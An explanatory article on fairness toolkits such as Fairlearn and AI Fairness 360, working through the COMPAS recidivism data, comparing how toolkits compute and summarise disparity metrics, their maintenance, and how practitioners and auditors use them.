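# Fairness toolkits and how company practitioners and independent researchers use them

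## What fairness toolkits measure and who uses them

A fairness toolkit is a software library, sometimes with a visual interface, that calculates how a model's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Many toolkits also include mitigation algorithms, which change the training data, the training process or the outputs to reduce these differences. The models might predict, for example, which applicants will repay a loan, which patients need extra care, or which defendants the police will arrest again. A bank or hospital can run a toolkit on its own model before release, and outsiders can run the same software on the data they can obtain.

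Statistical tests of this kind are older than machine learning. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that one of today's criteria has long been a standard in educational and psychological testing. The present toolkits grew out of work from 2016 and 2017. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method note for a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that a commercial score for predicting reoffending made different kinds of mistake about black and white defendants. Within a year, computer scientists and statisticians had published formal definitions of fair prediction and proofs about which of them can be satisfied together. Microsoft started Fairlearn, now one of the main open-source toolkits, in May 2018, and the project has had independent governance since 2021 (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*).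 The basic fairness metrics are simple fractions. Researchers have kept proposing others, and *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than fifty.

### Three columns of data

An assessment in Fairlearn starts from three columns with one row per person: the ground truth (the recorded outcome used to judge whether a prediction is right), the model's prediction, and the sensitive attribute by which the user wants to group people, such as sex, race or age. The software splits the rows by sensitive attribute and calculates a chosen measure for each group. It can also return the difference or ratio between groups, which is the usual form of a fairness metric. Weerts and colleagues call this procedure disaggregated evaluation. A team with several candidate models can plot them together, with overall performance on one axis and a fairness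 metric on the other.

Measuring a disparity requires having the sensitive attribute in the data, even if the model never uses it. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of American ZIP codes, which correlate so strongly with race that a model that isn't given race will pick it up indirectly. Deleting the race column can therefore leave a disparity in place while removing the data needed to measure it.

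None of the three columns describes the inside of the model, which is why someone outside a company can calculate these measures. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on how predictions, outcomes and the sensitive attribute occur together. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) tested how much access to a model's internals would help an auditor. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained other neural networks to act as auditors and estimate the gap between two groups in each classifier's average prediction. More queries and more computing capacity improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' hidden layers did. The classifiers had only five input features, so the result may not carry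 over to large systems, but it fits the definition of the gap as a difference in outputs.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that two situations with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical joint statistics, so an oblivious measure cannot distinguish them. A toolkit can thus report a disparity, a measured difference between groups, without establishing whether the difference is unjust.

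How the difference affects people depends on the kind of harm. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, separates allocation harms from quality-of-service harms. An allocation harm occurs when a system extends or withholds an opportunity, a resource or information, as in hiring and lending. Weerts and colleagues cite a system for recommending patients to a care-management programme that was less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group, even if it allocates nothing. Their example is computer vision with higher error rates on images of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. The user guide also lists stereotyping and erasure, as when a search engine completes a query with a stereotype or a text generator omits a group's history. Fairlearn concentrates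 on allocation and quality of service because they are the easiest to measure.

### The basic metrics, worked on the COMPAS data

Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica had to combine data on scores, race and reoffending from separate sources. It got the scores and race classifications from the sheriff's office through a public-records request. To determine who had reoffended, the reporters downloaded court records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth; in a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted people as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal offences. They treated every score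 above 4, the top of Northpointe's "low" band, as higher risk.

The counts for the two largest groups were these:

| | Higher risk, reoffended (true positives, TP) | Higher risk, did not (false positives, FP) | Low risk, reoffended (false negatives, FN) | Low risk, did not (true negatives, TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants (3,696) | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 |
| White defendants (2,454) | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 |

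Every basic metric is a ratio of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 64% | 67% |

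The base rate describes the people in the data, and the other five metrics describe the score. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision, here a higher-risk rating. The term "selection" fits hiring and lending, where being selected benefits the person, but a higher-risk rating is bad for a defendant, so a false positive is the error that harms them. The true positive rate is the share of people who reoffended who had received a higher-risk rating, and the false positive rate is the same share among people who did not reoffend. Precision is the share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffended.

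Two conditions for equality between groups recur throughout the field. Write Ŷ for the prediction (1 for higher risk), Y for the outcome (1 for reoffending) and A for the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = black) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = white)

COMPAS misses demographic parity by 24 percentage points, the gap between the shares of black and white defendants it rates high-risk. The white rate is 0.59 of the black rate. If the analyst counted a low-risk rating as the selection instead, the difference would still be 24 points but the ratio would be 0.63, so readers need to know which outcome a ratio refers to.

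Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the true positive rates to match and the false positive rates to match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = black, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = white, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

COMPAS misses the first by 20 points and the second by 21. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies the condition only to people with the favourable outcome, which here means defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, 55% of black defendants and 77% of white defendants got a low rating.

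Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. An employer can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. If COMPAS had predicted reoffending perfectly, it would have rated 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants as higher risk, a 12-point gap that violates demographic parity. Chouldechova also found demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending and set it aside.

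A serious argument for demographic parity is that equalized odds and precision both treat the recorded outcome as correct. But the record shows arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. Demographic parity compares selection rates, which need no ground truth, so biased arrest records cannot distort it directly. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, chose it for this reason in their simulated audit of a reoffending model. The choice between equalized odds and demographic parity depends largely on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes.

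### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica centred its case on the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had been rated low-risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the reporters had chosen the wrong criterion. The company tested whether a higher-risk rating carries the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this condition predictive parity, and it amounts to equal precision. Chouldechova reanalysed the same data and agreed that COMPAS meets it at the relevant cut-offs. ProPublica itself reported that 63% of higher-risk ratings proved right for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, a small gap that runs against the charge of bias. Other critics of the investigation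 checked calibration, a related condition under which each score from 1 to 10 means the same probability of reoffending in both groups, and found that COMPAS satisfied that too.

The company's argument has a practical basis. A judge sees the rating but doesn't know what the person will go on to do, so the rating needs to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score stood for different risks in two groups, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

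Both sides had their numbers right, and Chouldechova showed why the numbers had to come out that way. Take a group with base rate p. The score correctly flags a share of its reoffenders equal to the true positive rate (TPR). If the precision is PPV (for positive predictive value, its other name), then every correct flag brings with it (1 − PPV) / PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect flags by the number of people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

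FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.06 for the black defendants and 0.65 for the white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as those odds. With the actual base rates and some round numbers for an imaginary score, the equation gives the following:

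| Equal in both groups | Unequal as a result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 60%, true positive rate 60% | False positive rate | 42% | 26% |
| Precision 60%, false positive rate 30% | True positive rate | 42% | 69% |
| True positive rate 60%, false positive rate 30% | Precision | 68% | 56% |

The last row shows what ProPublica's criterion would have required. A higher-risk rating would mean a 68% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and 56% for a white one, which is the situation Northpointe objected to. The middle row has equal precision and equal false positive rates, but only if the score misses a far larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

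Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend (x), and the same average score in both groups for people who do not (y). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate (p), so px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

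The algebra explains where the imbalance ProPublica found comes from, but the imbalance is more than an artefact because real people received the wrong ratings. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy in which defendants rated high risk get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the races is then the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating added a year in custody, the 21-point gap in the Broward data would mean that black non-reoffenders would spend about two and a half months longer in custody, on average, than white ones. A false positive would do far less damage if a high score brought help instead of punishment.

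Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and precision in the tables above are therefore probably too high, but the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica's case depends, hardly change.

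No toolkit can settle a conflict between fairness metrics. According to Fairlearn, such conflicts come from different understandings of fairness, and someone has to decide which one suits the case.

### Who uses the toolkits

The parties to the COMPAS dispute, which began before Fairlearn existed, resemble the people who use toolkits now. They were a company defending its product, journalists testing that product from outside, and academics working on the data the journalists published.

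Practitioners are the people who build, evaluate or manage a model inside the organisation that develops or uses it. They want to know whether the model is fit to release and, if not, what to change. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners try two toolkits for the first time and surveyed others. Practitioners wanted software they could learn quickly and fit into their existing work, with results they could explain to colleagues without technical training. They can run the model whenever they like, so they have its predictions. Ground truth is less complete, because a lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The sensitive attribute may be missing altogether if the company never asked its customers for their race.

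More recent interviews suggest that many practitioners do not use fairness metrics. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), no more than three of 26 interviewees used explicit ones, and a larger number used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) also found that software companies rarely use the tools from the research literature in everyday testing. The COMPAS table shows the risk of relying on accuracy, which is almost the same for the two groups (64% and 67%). A team that checked only accuracy would have missed the dispute.

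External auditors are academics, journalists, civil-society groups or regulators who test a deployed system that someone else runs. They want findings they can defend if the owner contests them, and they work with whichever columns they can get. ProPublica had all three columns. Zaccour and colleagues recount that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables of counts like the one above when it examined the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection for childcare allowances in 2021. Those were enough to calculate the metrics for men and women, and the analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. When the French group La Quadrature du Net audited a fraud-detection algorithm at the family allowance fund in 2023, it had neither predictions nor a dataset with outcomes, so it rebuilt the model from what it knew of the design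 and ran invented typical cases through it.

Methods researchers are academics who develop or compare fairness metrics and algorithms. They want results that other researchers can reproduce and compare, so they usually work on public datasets such as ProPublica's, which already include all three columns. They generally lack access to a live system and the people it affects. Zaccour and colleagues observe that computer science research on fairness often assumes access to sensitive attributes, which is reasonable for a public benchmark but much less so in a real audit. A method that performs well in a paper may therefore need a column that neither a practitioner nor an auditor has.

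Most toolkits are designed for people who can program. Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard for non-programmers, showing four metrics for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the group that the system disadvantaged most, but they understood the metrics less well. Their median score on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards.

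## Choosing a toolkit

Anyone who has the three columns of data (ground truth, predictions and sensitive attribute) can choose among several free toolkits. Five well-known ones are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Fairlearn, Aequitas, the What-If Tool and Fairness Indicators. They calculate many of the same things, but differ more in the form of data they need, the models they suit and whether anyone still updates them. The release dates below come from a comparison on Fairlearn's website, current to June 2026.

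| Toolkit and maker | Input for an assessment | Metrics | Models | Interface | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM Research) | A dataset with true outcomes and a copy with predictions; the user names the privileged and unprivileged groups | About 70, for groups and individuals | Mainly binary classifiers | Python code | 0.6.1, April 2024 |
| Fairlearn (began at Microsoft Research) | Columns of outcomes, predictions and sensitive attributes | Any standard performance measure, split by group | Any classifier or regression model | Python code, with charts | 0.14.0, June 2026 |
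| Aequitas (Data Science for Social Good Foundation) | One table with outcomes, model output and sensitive attributes | Selection rates and error rates, compared as ratios | Binary classifiers | Python code, with charts | 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| What-If Tool (Google) | A trained model and data to run through it | Performance and fairness measures for subgroups | Classifiers and regression models | Visual, no programming | 1.8.1, October 2021 |
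| Fairness Indicators (Google) | A TensorFlow model and evaluation data | Common fairness metrics at several cut-offs, with confidence intervals | Binary and multiclass classifiers | Python code, with charts | 0.52.0, June 2026 (underlying library) |

A binary classifier sorts cases into two categories, such as higher and lower risk. A multiclass classifier sorts them into three or more, and a regression model predicts a quantity, such as a salary.

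### What each toolkit contains

AI Fairness 360 has the largest catalogue of the five toolkits. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* presented it as a collection of metrics for datasets and models, and of bias mitigation algorithms. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) counted 70 fairness measures in it. The toolkit's main class for evaluating classifiers takes one dataset with the true outcomes and another with the predictions, and both must have binary labels. The user must also specify which label is favourable and which groups are privileged.

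Some of its metrics look at individuals instead of groups. One, called consistency, measures whether similar people receive similar labels. Another, the generalized entropy index, adapts a way of measuring inequality. As AI Fairness 360's *aif360.metrics.ClassificationMetric* defines it, each person has a benefit of

b = ŷ − y + 1

where ŷ is the prediction and y the true outcome, each coded 1 if favourable and 0 if not. A correct prediction gives a benefit of 1. A person who wrongly gets the favourable prediction has a benefit of 2, and a person who wrongly misses it has 0. The index then measures how unevenly these benefits fall across everyone in the data. It needs no sensitive attribute, so a team can calculate it when that column is missing, but for the same reason it can't show whether one group does worse than another. A separate between-group version does use the groups.

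Fairlearn has a smaller set of ready-made fairness metrics and a more general way of building them. Its central component, MetricFrame, takes any function that scores predictions against outcomes, such as accuracy, false positive rate or a measure from the user's own field, and applies it to each group. The groups can combine several attributes, such as race and sex. Because the calculation uses only the model's outputs, it works for any classifier or regression model, although Fairlearn's developers have not studied its use on image or text data. The mitigation algorithms work only with models that have the "fit" and "predict" functions (for training and for making predictions) conventional in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. Fairlearn has no tool for detecting bias in a dataset and no automated advice on which mitigation algorithm to use.

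Fairlearn once had a dashboard, but Microsoft took it over and it is now part of the company's Responsible AI Toolbox. In Fairlearn itself, users draw ordinary charts with Python code.

Aequitas takes a table with one column for the true outcome, one for the model's output, and one for each sensitive attribute. It counts true and false positives and negatives for each group and calculates rates like those in the COMPAS example. The toolkit's examples include a notebook that audits COMPAS. Feedzai, whose researchers now work on the toolkit, says on its page *Aequitas* that the intended users include policymakers as well as data scientists and researchers.

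A later addition to Aequitas is particularly useful to methods researchers. *Aequitas Flow*, by Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, describes a pipeline that trains models with different fairness methods, tunes them and compares the results. The pipeline calls Fairlearn's algorithms for some of these methods, so a team that picks Aequitas may still be running Fairlearn code. The package includes two families of datasets, one on bank-account fraud and one called FolkTables.

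Unlike the other four toolkits, the What-If Tool lets users explore a model by hand. SourcePulse's *what-if-tool* describes a visual interface that needs no programming and runs inside a notebook (a document that combines code, results and charts) or inside TensorBoard, Google's viewer for machine-learning experiments. Users load a trained model and some data, change a person's details and see how the prediction changes. They can also compare subgroups. An outsider with only a file of past decisions can't use the interactive part, because it has to rerun the model on the altered data.

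Google wrote Fairness Indicators for much larger jobs. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* explains that many existing tools did not work well on large datasets and models, and Google wanted one for systems with billions of users. The library calculates common metrics for each group at several cut-offs at once. For COMPAS, where the choice of cut-off was one of the points in dispute, it would show the results for cut-offs of 4 and 7 side by side. The calculations run on TensorFlow Model Analysis, a library that, according to TensorFlow, requires both TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and Apache Beam, which can spread a calculation over many computers. These requirements are reasonable for a company that already uses TensorFlow, but an auditor with a few thousand rows of data would probably find them burdensome.

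Four other packages may suit particular cases:

- Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox builds on Fairlearn and contains the dashboard that Fairlearn gave up, so it is the natural choice for a team that wants Fairlearn's calculations with a visual interface.
- Amazon SageMaker Clarify is a managed service, meaning that Amazon runs it for customers of its cloud.
- LiFT, the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, is for companies whose data already sit in Spark, a system for processing very large datasets.
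- OxonFair, which researchers at Oxford published in 2024, concentrates on enforcing fairness constraints in binary classifiers, including classifiers of images and text.

Most other toolkits are similar to these. Of the 62 projects that Mim and colleagues collected, 52 handled classification and 34 handled regression, while only 10 supported language models or other text systems. Thirty could only detect bias. Python accounted for 84% of the programming languages across the collection and R for 10%. A few projects don't calculate anything. Deon, for instance, gives teams an ethics checklist to discuss.

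### How toolkits summarise the same data

Given the COMPAS counts, every toolkit should compute the same false positive rates, 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Results can differ when a toolkit reduces several rates to one number. Equalized odds, for example, involves a gap in true positive rates and a gap in false positive rates, and a toolkit can combine them in more than one way.

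For COMPAS the gaps are 0.197 and 0.214, and both rates are higher for black defendants. By default, the equalized odds difference in Fairlearn is the larger gap, so the answer is 0.214. AI Fairness 360 has a metric called average odds difference:

½ [(FPR unprivileged − FPR privileged) + (TPR unprivileged − TPR privileged)]

With black defendants as the unprivileged group and a higher-risk rating as the positive label, this comes to +0.206. If the user instead sets a low-risk rating as the favourable label, which better fits a defendant's interests, both gaps change sign and the result becomes −0.206. To two decimal places, the toolkits give the same size of disparity, 0.21.

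The two metrics agree on COMPAS only because both gaps have the same sign. Suppose an invented classifier has a true positive rate of 70% for group A and 60% for group B, and a false positive rate of 20% for A and 30% for B. It is worse for group B on both rates, missing more real cases and raising more false alarms. The gap between A and B is +0.10 for true positives and −0.10 for false positives. Fairlearn's metric gives 0.10, but the average odds difference is zero because the gaps cancel.

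This weakness matters in practice because a model that works less well for one group, the quality-of-service harm described earlier, tends to produce gaps in opposite directions. AI Fairness 360's documentation adds to the risk with the comment "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." Equal odds always give a value of zero, but a value of zero doesn't always indicate equal odds, because two gaps can cancel.

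Fairlearn's developers discovered the difference when a contributor proposed adding average odds to their toolkit. In the discussion, recorded in Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one maintainer pointed out that AI Fairness 360 lets gaps with opposite signs cancel. Another was "very surprised", since people look at the two rates separately to see what overall accuracy hides. They settled on an option that averages the absolute values of the gaps. One participant also advised reporting the false positive and false negative rates separately, so that any trade-off between them is visible.

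AI Fairness 360 contains safer alternatives. Its equalized odds difference takes the larger gap, as Fairlearn's does, and its average absolute odds difference averages the absolute values of the gaps. A user of either toolkit can therefore get either kind of answer, and readers learn little from the toolkit's name unless the report also names the metric.

Even the name of the metric may not be enough. Jurity, a library from the investment company Fidelity, also has a metric called average odds. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* gives a formula that subtracts one group's true positive rate from the other's, but subtracts the false positive rates in the opposite order. On COMPAS the two gaps nearly cancel, and the result is 0.008, which a reader could take for near-perfect fairness. The same formula does detect the problem in the invented classifier.

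| Metric (size, ignoring the sign) | COMPAS | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference, default | 0.214 | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn, the same function with averaging | 0.206 | 0.10 |
| AI Fairness 360, equalized odds difference | 0.214 | 0.10 |
| AI Fairness 360, average odds difference | 0.206 | 0 |
| AI Fairness 360, average absolute odds difference | 0.206 | 0.10 |
| Jurity, average odds | 0.008 | 0.10 |

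Jurity's number is still meaningful, because the true positive rate minus the false positive rate shows how well a score separates people who reoffend from people who don't. For COMPAS that difference is 27 percentage points for black defendants and 29 for white defendants, so the score separates them about equally well in each group. ProPublica objected that COMPAS rated a much higher share of black defendants than white defendants as higher risk, both among those who went on to reoffend and among those who didn't. AI Fairness 360's average detects that kind of disparity but can miss a difference in accuracy, and Jurity's does the opposite.

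The choice of favourable label can also change both the sign of a metric and the people it covers. AI Fairness 360's equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, where "positive" means favourable. If a low-risk rating is the favourable label, the metric compares people who did not reoffend and gives −0.214 for COMPAS. If the labels are reversed, it compares people who did reoffend and gives +0.197. A programmer who keeps the dataset's original coding may not notice which group the metric covers.

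Toolkits also differ in how they compare more than two groups. If the data contain six racial categories, Fairlearn by default reports the difference between the highest and lowest rates among the six. The user does not have to label any group privileged, but the result does not show which groups produced it, and a very small group can determine it. AI Fairness 360 requires the user to sort the groups into privileged and unprivileged first. The result then shows which of the two has the higher rate, but it depends on a classification that someone may challenge.

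Aequitas compares groups by ratios. The COMPAS false positive rate for black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which sounds more serious than a difference of 0.214, though both figures come from the same counts. When rates are low, a small difference can produce a large ratio. Error rates of 2% and 1%, for example, differ by only 0.01 but have a ratio of 2. AI Fairness 360 can report both ratios and differences. Its "disparate impact" metric divides the unprivileged group's selection rate by the privileged group's, so its value depends on which rating counts as being selected.

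Aequitas's "predicted positive rate" is easy to mistake for the selection rate that other toolkits report. It is the share of all higher-risk ratings that went to a given group. Of the higher-risk ratings given to the two groups in the COMPAS table, black defendants received 72%, partly because there were more of them in the data. Aequitas calls the selection rate "predicted prevalence", and for black defendants in COMPAS it is 59%.

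A user can quickly catch most of these problems by entering the COMPAS counts into a new toolkit, calculating the intended metric and checking the answer by hand. A finding that others need to verify should include each group's rates, the formula and the label that counts as positive.

### Which projects are still maintained

Maintenance differs widely among the five toolkits. The Python package site piwheels lists Fairlearn releases in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* shows version 0.15.0 in development. Aequitas also had releases in 2026, as did the library that Fairness Indicators is built on. That library is still below version 1.0, and its developers warn that updates may break code written for earlier versions.

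IBM's AI Fairness 360 has been less active. In October 2026 its newest version on the Python Package Index, from which most users install Python software, was still 0.6.1, released two and a half years earlier. The What-If Tool has gone five years without a release. Its developers last changed the code in September 2024, according to data that Ecosyste.ms collected in May 2025, and the newest conversation in its official Google Groups forum dates from October 2023.

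These differences are typical of the field. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, searched GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. They started from a list of known fairness tools, drew up keywords from it and took the top ten results for each keyword. They then used a machine-learning model, trained on 1,003 other projects, to classify each fairness project by its recent activity:

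| Status | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Active | 32.2% |
| Inactive | 62.7% |
| Archived, so that nobody can change the code | 5.1% |

The paper gives the total as 50, 61 and 62 projects in different places. The percentages in the table fit 59 projects best (19 active, 37 inactive and 3 archived), so "about 60" is the safest description. The paper also reports that 53% of projects became inactive within their first three years.

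About 43% of the projects came from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals. Mim and colleagues found that projects backed by a company or another non-academic organisation were the most steadily active. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones, a statistically significant difference, but the number of forks (copies that other users make to build on the code) did not differ significantly. A prospective user can therefore learn more about whether a project is active from its number of contributors than from its popularity. For example, AI Fairness 360 had 838 forks, twice as many as Fairlearn's 418, but Fairlearn has had several releases since AI Fairness 360's last one.

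The study covers only public GitHub projects that its keyword search could find, and a model's estimate of activity can be wrong. Activity is also a weak substitute for releases. The companion study by Mim and colleagues counted a project as active if its code had changed within the past year. By that measure, the What-If Tool and AI Fairness 360 were active, and LiFT and the public code for SageMaker Clarify were inactive. This classification does not cover the Clarify service, which Amazon sells separately.

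A toolkit's calculations stay correct after its developers stop updating it. The formula for the false positive rate, for example, is the same as in 2016, and a researcher who wants to reproduce an old result may prefer the old version. But Python and its libraries keep changing, so an inactive toolkit may stop installing or conflict with newer packages. Updates can also cause compatibility problems. Fairlearn now requires Python 3.11 or later, so a company on an older version of Python has to upgrade or use an earlier Fairlearn release.

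### Reviews of toolkits against users' needs

In an early comparison, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee and Singh examined six prominent open-source toolkits, including AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool. According to Mim and colleagues, who extended the work four years later, they compared metrics, supported models and mitigation algorithms, and found differences in design, features and intended audience. Lee and Singh also found that many practitioners did not know what tools existed, and that people who went looking struggled to choose. The later count of about 60 projects suggests that choosing has become harder, although a high share of them are inactive, which leaves fewer sensible candidates.

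In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness testing tools from an earlier literature review. They gave each tool two hours, reasoning that a professional tester would spend about that long before moving on. Two researchers worked through the tools independently. They could install and use only five: LTDD, Fairea, scikit-fairness, FairRepair and RULER. The others were unusable because of outdated programming languages, package conflicts, broken links and poor instructions.

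All five toolkits that passed required knowledge of Python, and none had an interface designed for professional testers. Four had received no updates since their research projects ended and worked mainly with particular binary datasets, such as the COMPAS data. LTDD could examine only one sensitive attribute at a time. The researchers preferred scikit-fairness, which had good documentation, regular updates and support for a wider range of data.

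These results apply less directly to the main toolkits than a reader might assume from the headline figure. Many of the 41 tools came out of single research papers, and many do a different job from a fairness toolkit. They generate artificial test cases, such as two applicants who differ only in sex, and look for changes in the model's answer. AI Fairness 360 and LiFT were among the 41 but did not make the final five. It is puzzling that AI Fairness 360 was excluded, because Nguyen and colleagues list its package among the things they installed to run LTDD. This is possibly because its metrics work immediately after installation, while some of its algorithms need additional packages, as AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started* warns. The "Aequitas" among the 41 appears to be a test generator unrelated to the toolkit of the same name. The study is therefore good evidence that research code is hard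 to reuse, but weak evidence about the five toolkits in the first table.

Many companies build models with AutoML, software that selects and tunes a model automatically, and so never choose a fairness toolkit. In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) tested eight AutoML products for use in hiring. Four were code libraries (AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and the Python version of H2O AutoML), and four had graphical interfaces, among them DataRobot and Dataiku. Narayanan used each product as a non-expert business user might, looking for ways to find bias, correct it and document the result. In a separate test, Narayanan used the products to train models on human-resources datasets and calculated their demographic parity difference, equalized odds and other metrics.

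Very few of the products had dashboards that showed group fairness metrics. The code libraries helped least, and their users often had to write their own calculations or bring in another package. Most products also did little to explain where a disparity came from. Narayanan does credit DataRobot and Dataiku with adding features such as bias detection, but a company should not assume that an automated product has checked for disparities. If the product can export its predictions, the team can match them with outcomes and sensitive attributes and run the assessment in Fairlearn or Aequitas.

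### What should decide the choice

A company team can choose a toolkit mostly by the type of model it has and the software it already uses. Aequitas and the main evaluation class in AI Fairness 360 are designed for two possible outcomes, so a team that predicts salaries or sorts customers into five categories can rule them out and use Fairlearn. A team with a binary classifier in Python can use any of the three. Fairness Indicators suits a company that already runs TensorFlow on very large datasets. If managers or lawyers need to explore the results without programming, the Responsible AI Toolbox is a safer choice than the What-If Tool, which has gone a long time without a release.

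Such a team will run the assessment many times, so it should give a lot of weight to how well a toolkit is maintained. Fairlearn's developers advise monitoring a model after release, since users' behaviour and the data on vulnerable groups can change. A toolkit that stops working after a routine software upgrade would interrupt that monitoring. The number of available metrics matters much less, because a team needs only a few that fit its decision, and Fairlearn lets it add one that is missing.

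A team can use different toolkits to measure and mitigate disparities. For example, it can measure them with Fairlearn and try an algorithm from AI Fairness 360, as long as it calculates the metrics the same way before and after mitigation. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might come from a change in the formula.

An external auditor usually has less data and no control over the model, so the choice of toolkit depends first on what the auditor has. Fairlearn and Aequitas both work from a file of outcomes, predictions and sensitive attributes, while the What-If Tool needs a model to query. An auditor who has only a table of counts for each group, as the Dutch human-rights institute did, can calculate every metric in the COMPAS table with a spreadsheet and doesn't need a toolkit.

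The auditor also has to expect a challenge from the system's owner. Simple rates for each group are easier to defend than a combined score, and they let the owner's experts repeat the calculation. Publishing the code and the exact toolkit version also helps. An auditor who uses AI Fairness 360 should be ready to explain why one group counts as privileged, a choice that Fairlearn's default metrics don't require.

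Methods researchers have more reason to value a large catalogue of metrics and algorithms. AI Fairness 360 collects many published ones in one place, and Aequitas Flow automates comparisons between methods. An old release can be an advantage for these researchers, because another laboratory can use the same fixed version to repeat an experiment exactly, as long as the paper also records the versions of Python and the other libraries.

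## How company teams use toolkits

A company team has to decide what its model should predict, which groups to compare and which differences matter before it can get a useful number from a toolkit. Researchers have studied these decisions mostly by interviewing practitioners or watching small numbers of them work. Their studies suggest that a toolkit can change what teams decide, sometimes only because its example code is easy to copy.

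### Turning a school's problem into code

In a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to build a model that would help Portuguese secondary schools direct tutoring to the students who needed it. The data covered about 650 students and included their grades, sex, address and parents' education. The researchers avoided well-known data such as the COMPAS records because they wanted to see how people approached an unfamiliar problem.

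Forty-one people responded to the call for participants, and eleven completed the study. All eleven had come across fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Each spent 30 to 60 minutes alone exploring the data, deciding what to predict and training a model. Then, in an hour-long interview, they looked through Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to apply it to their model, describing their thoughts aloud.

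Seven participants originally set the problem up as regression, but five of them switched to classification after seeing that both toolkits supported it more. One replaced a linear regression with a decision tree because Fairlearn's example notebook used one. Only two people in the study objected to letting the software determine the type of problem.

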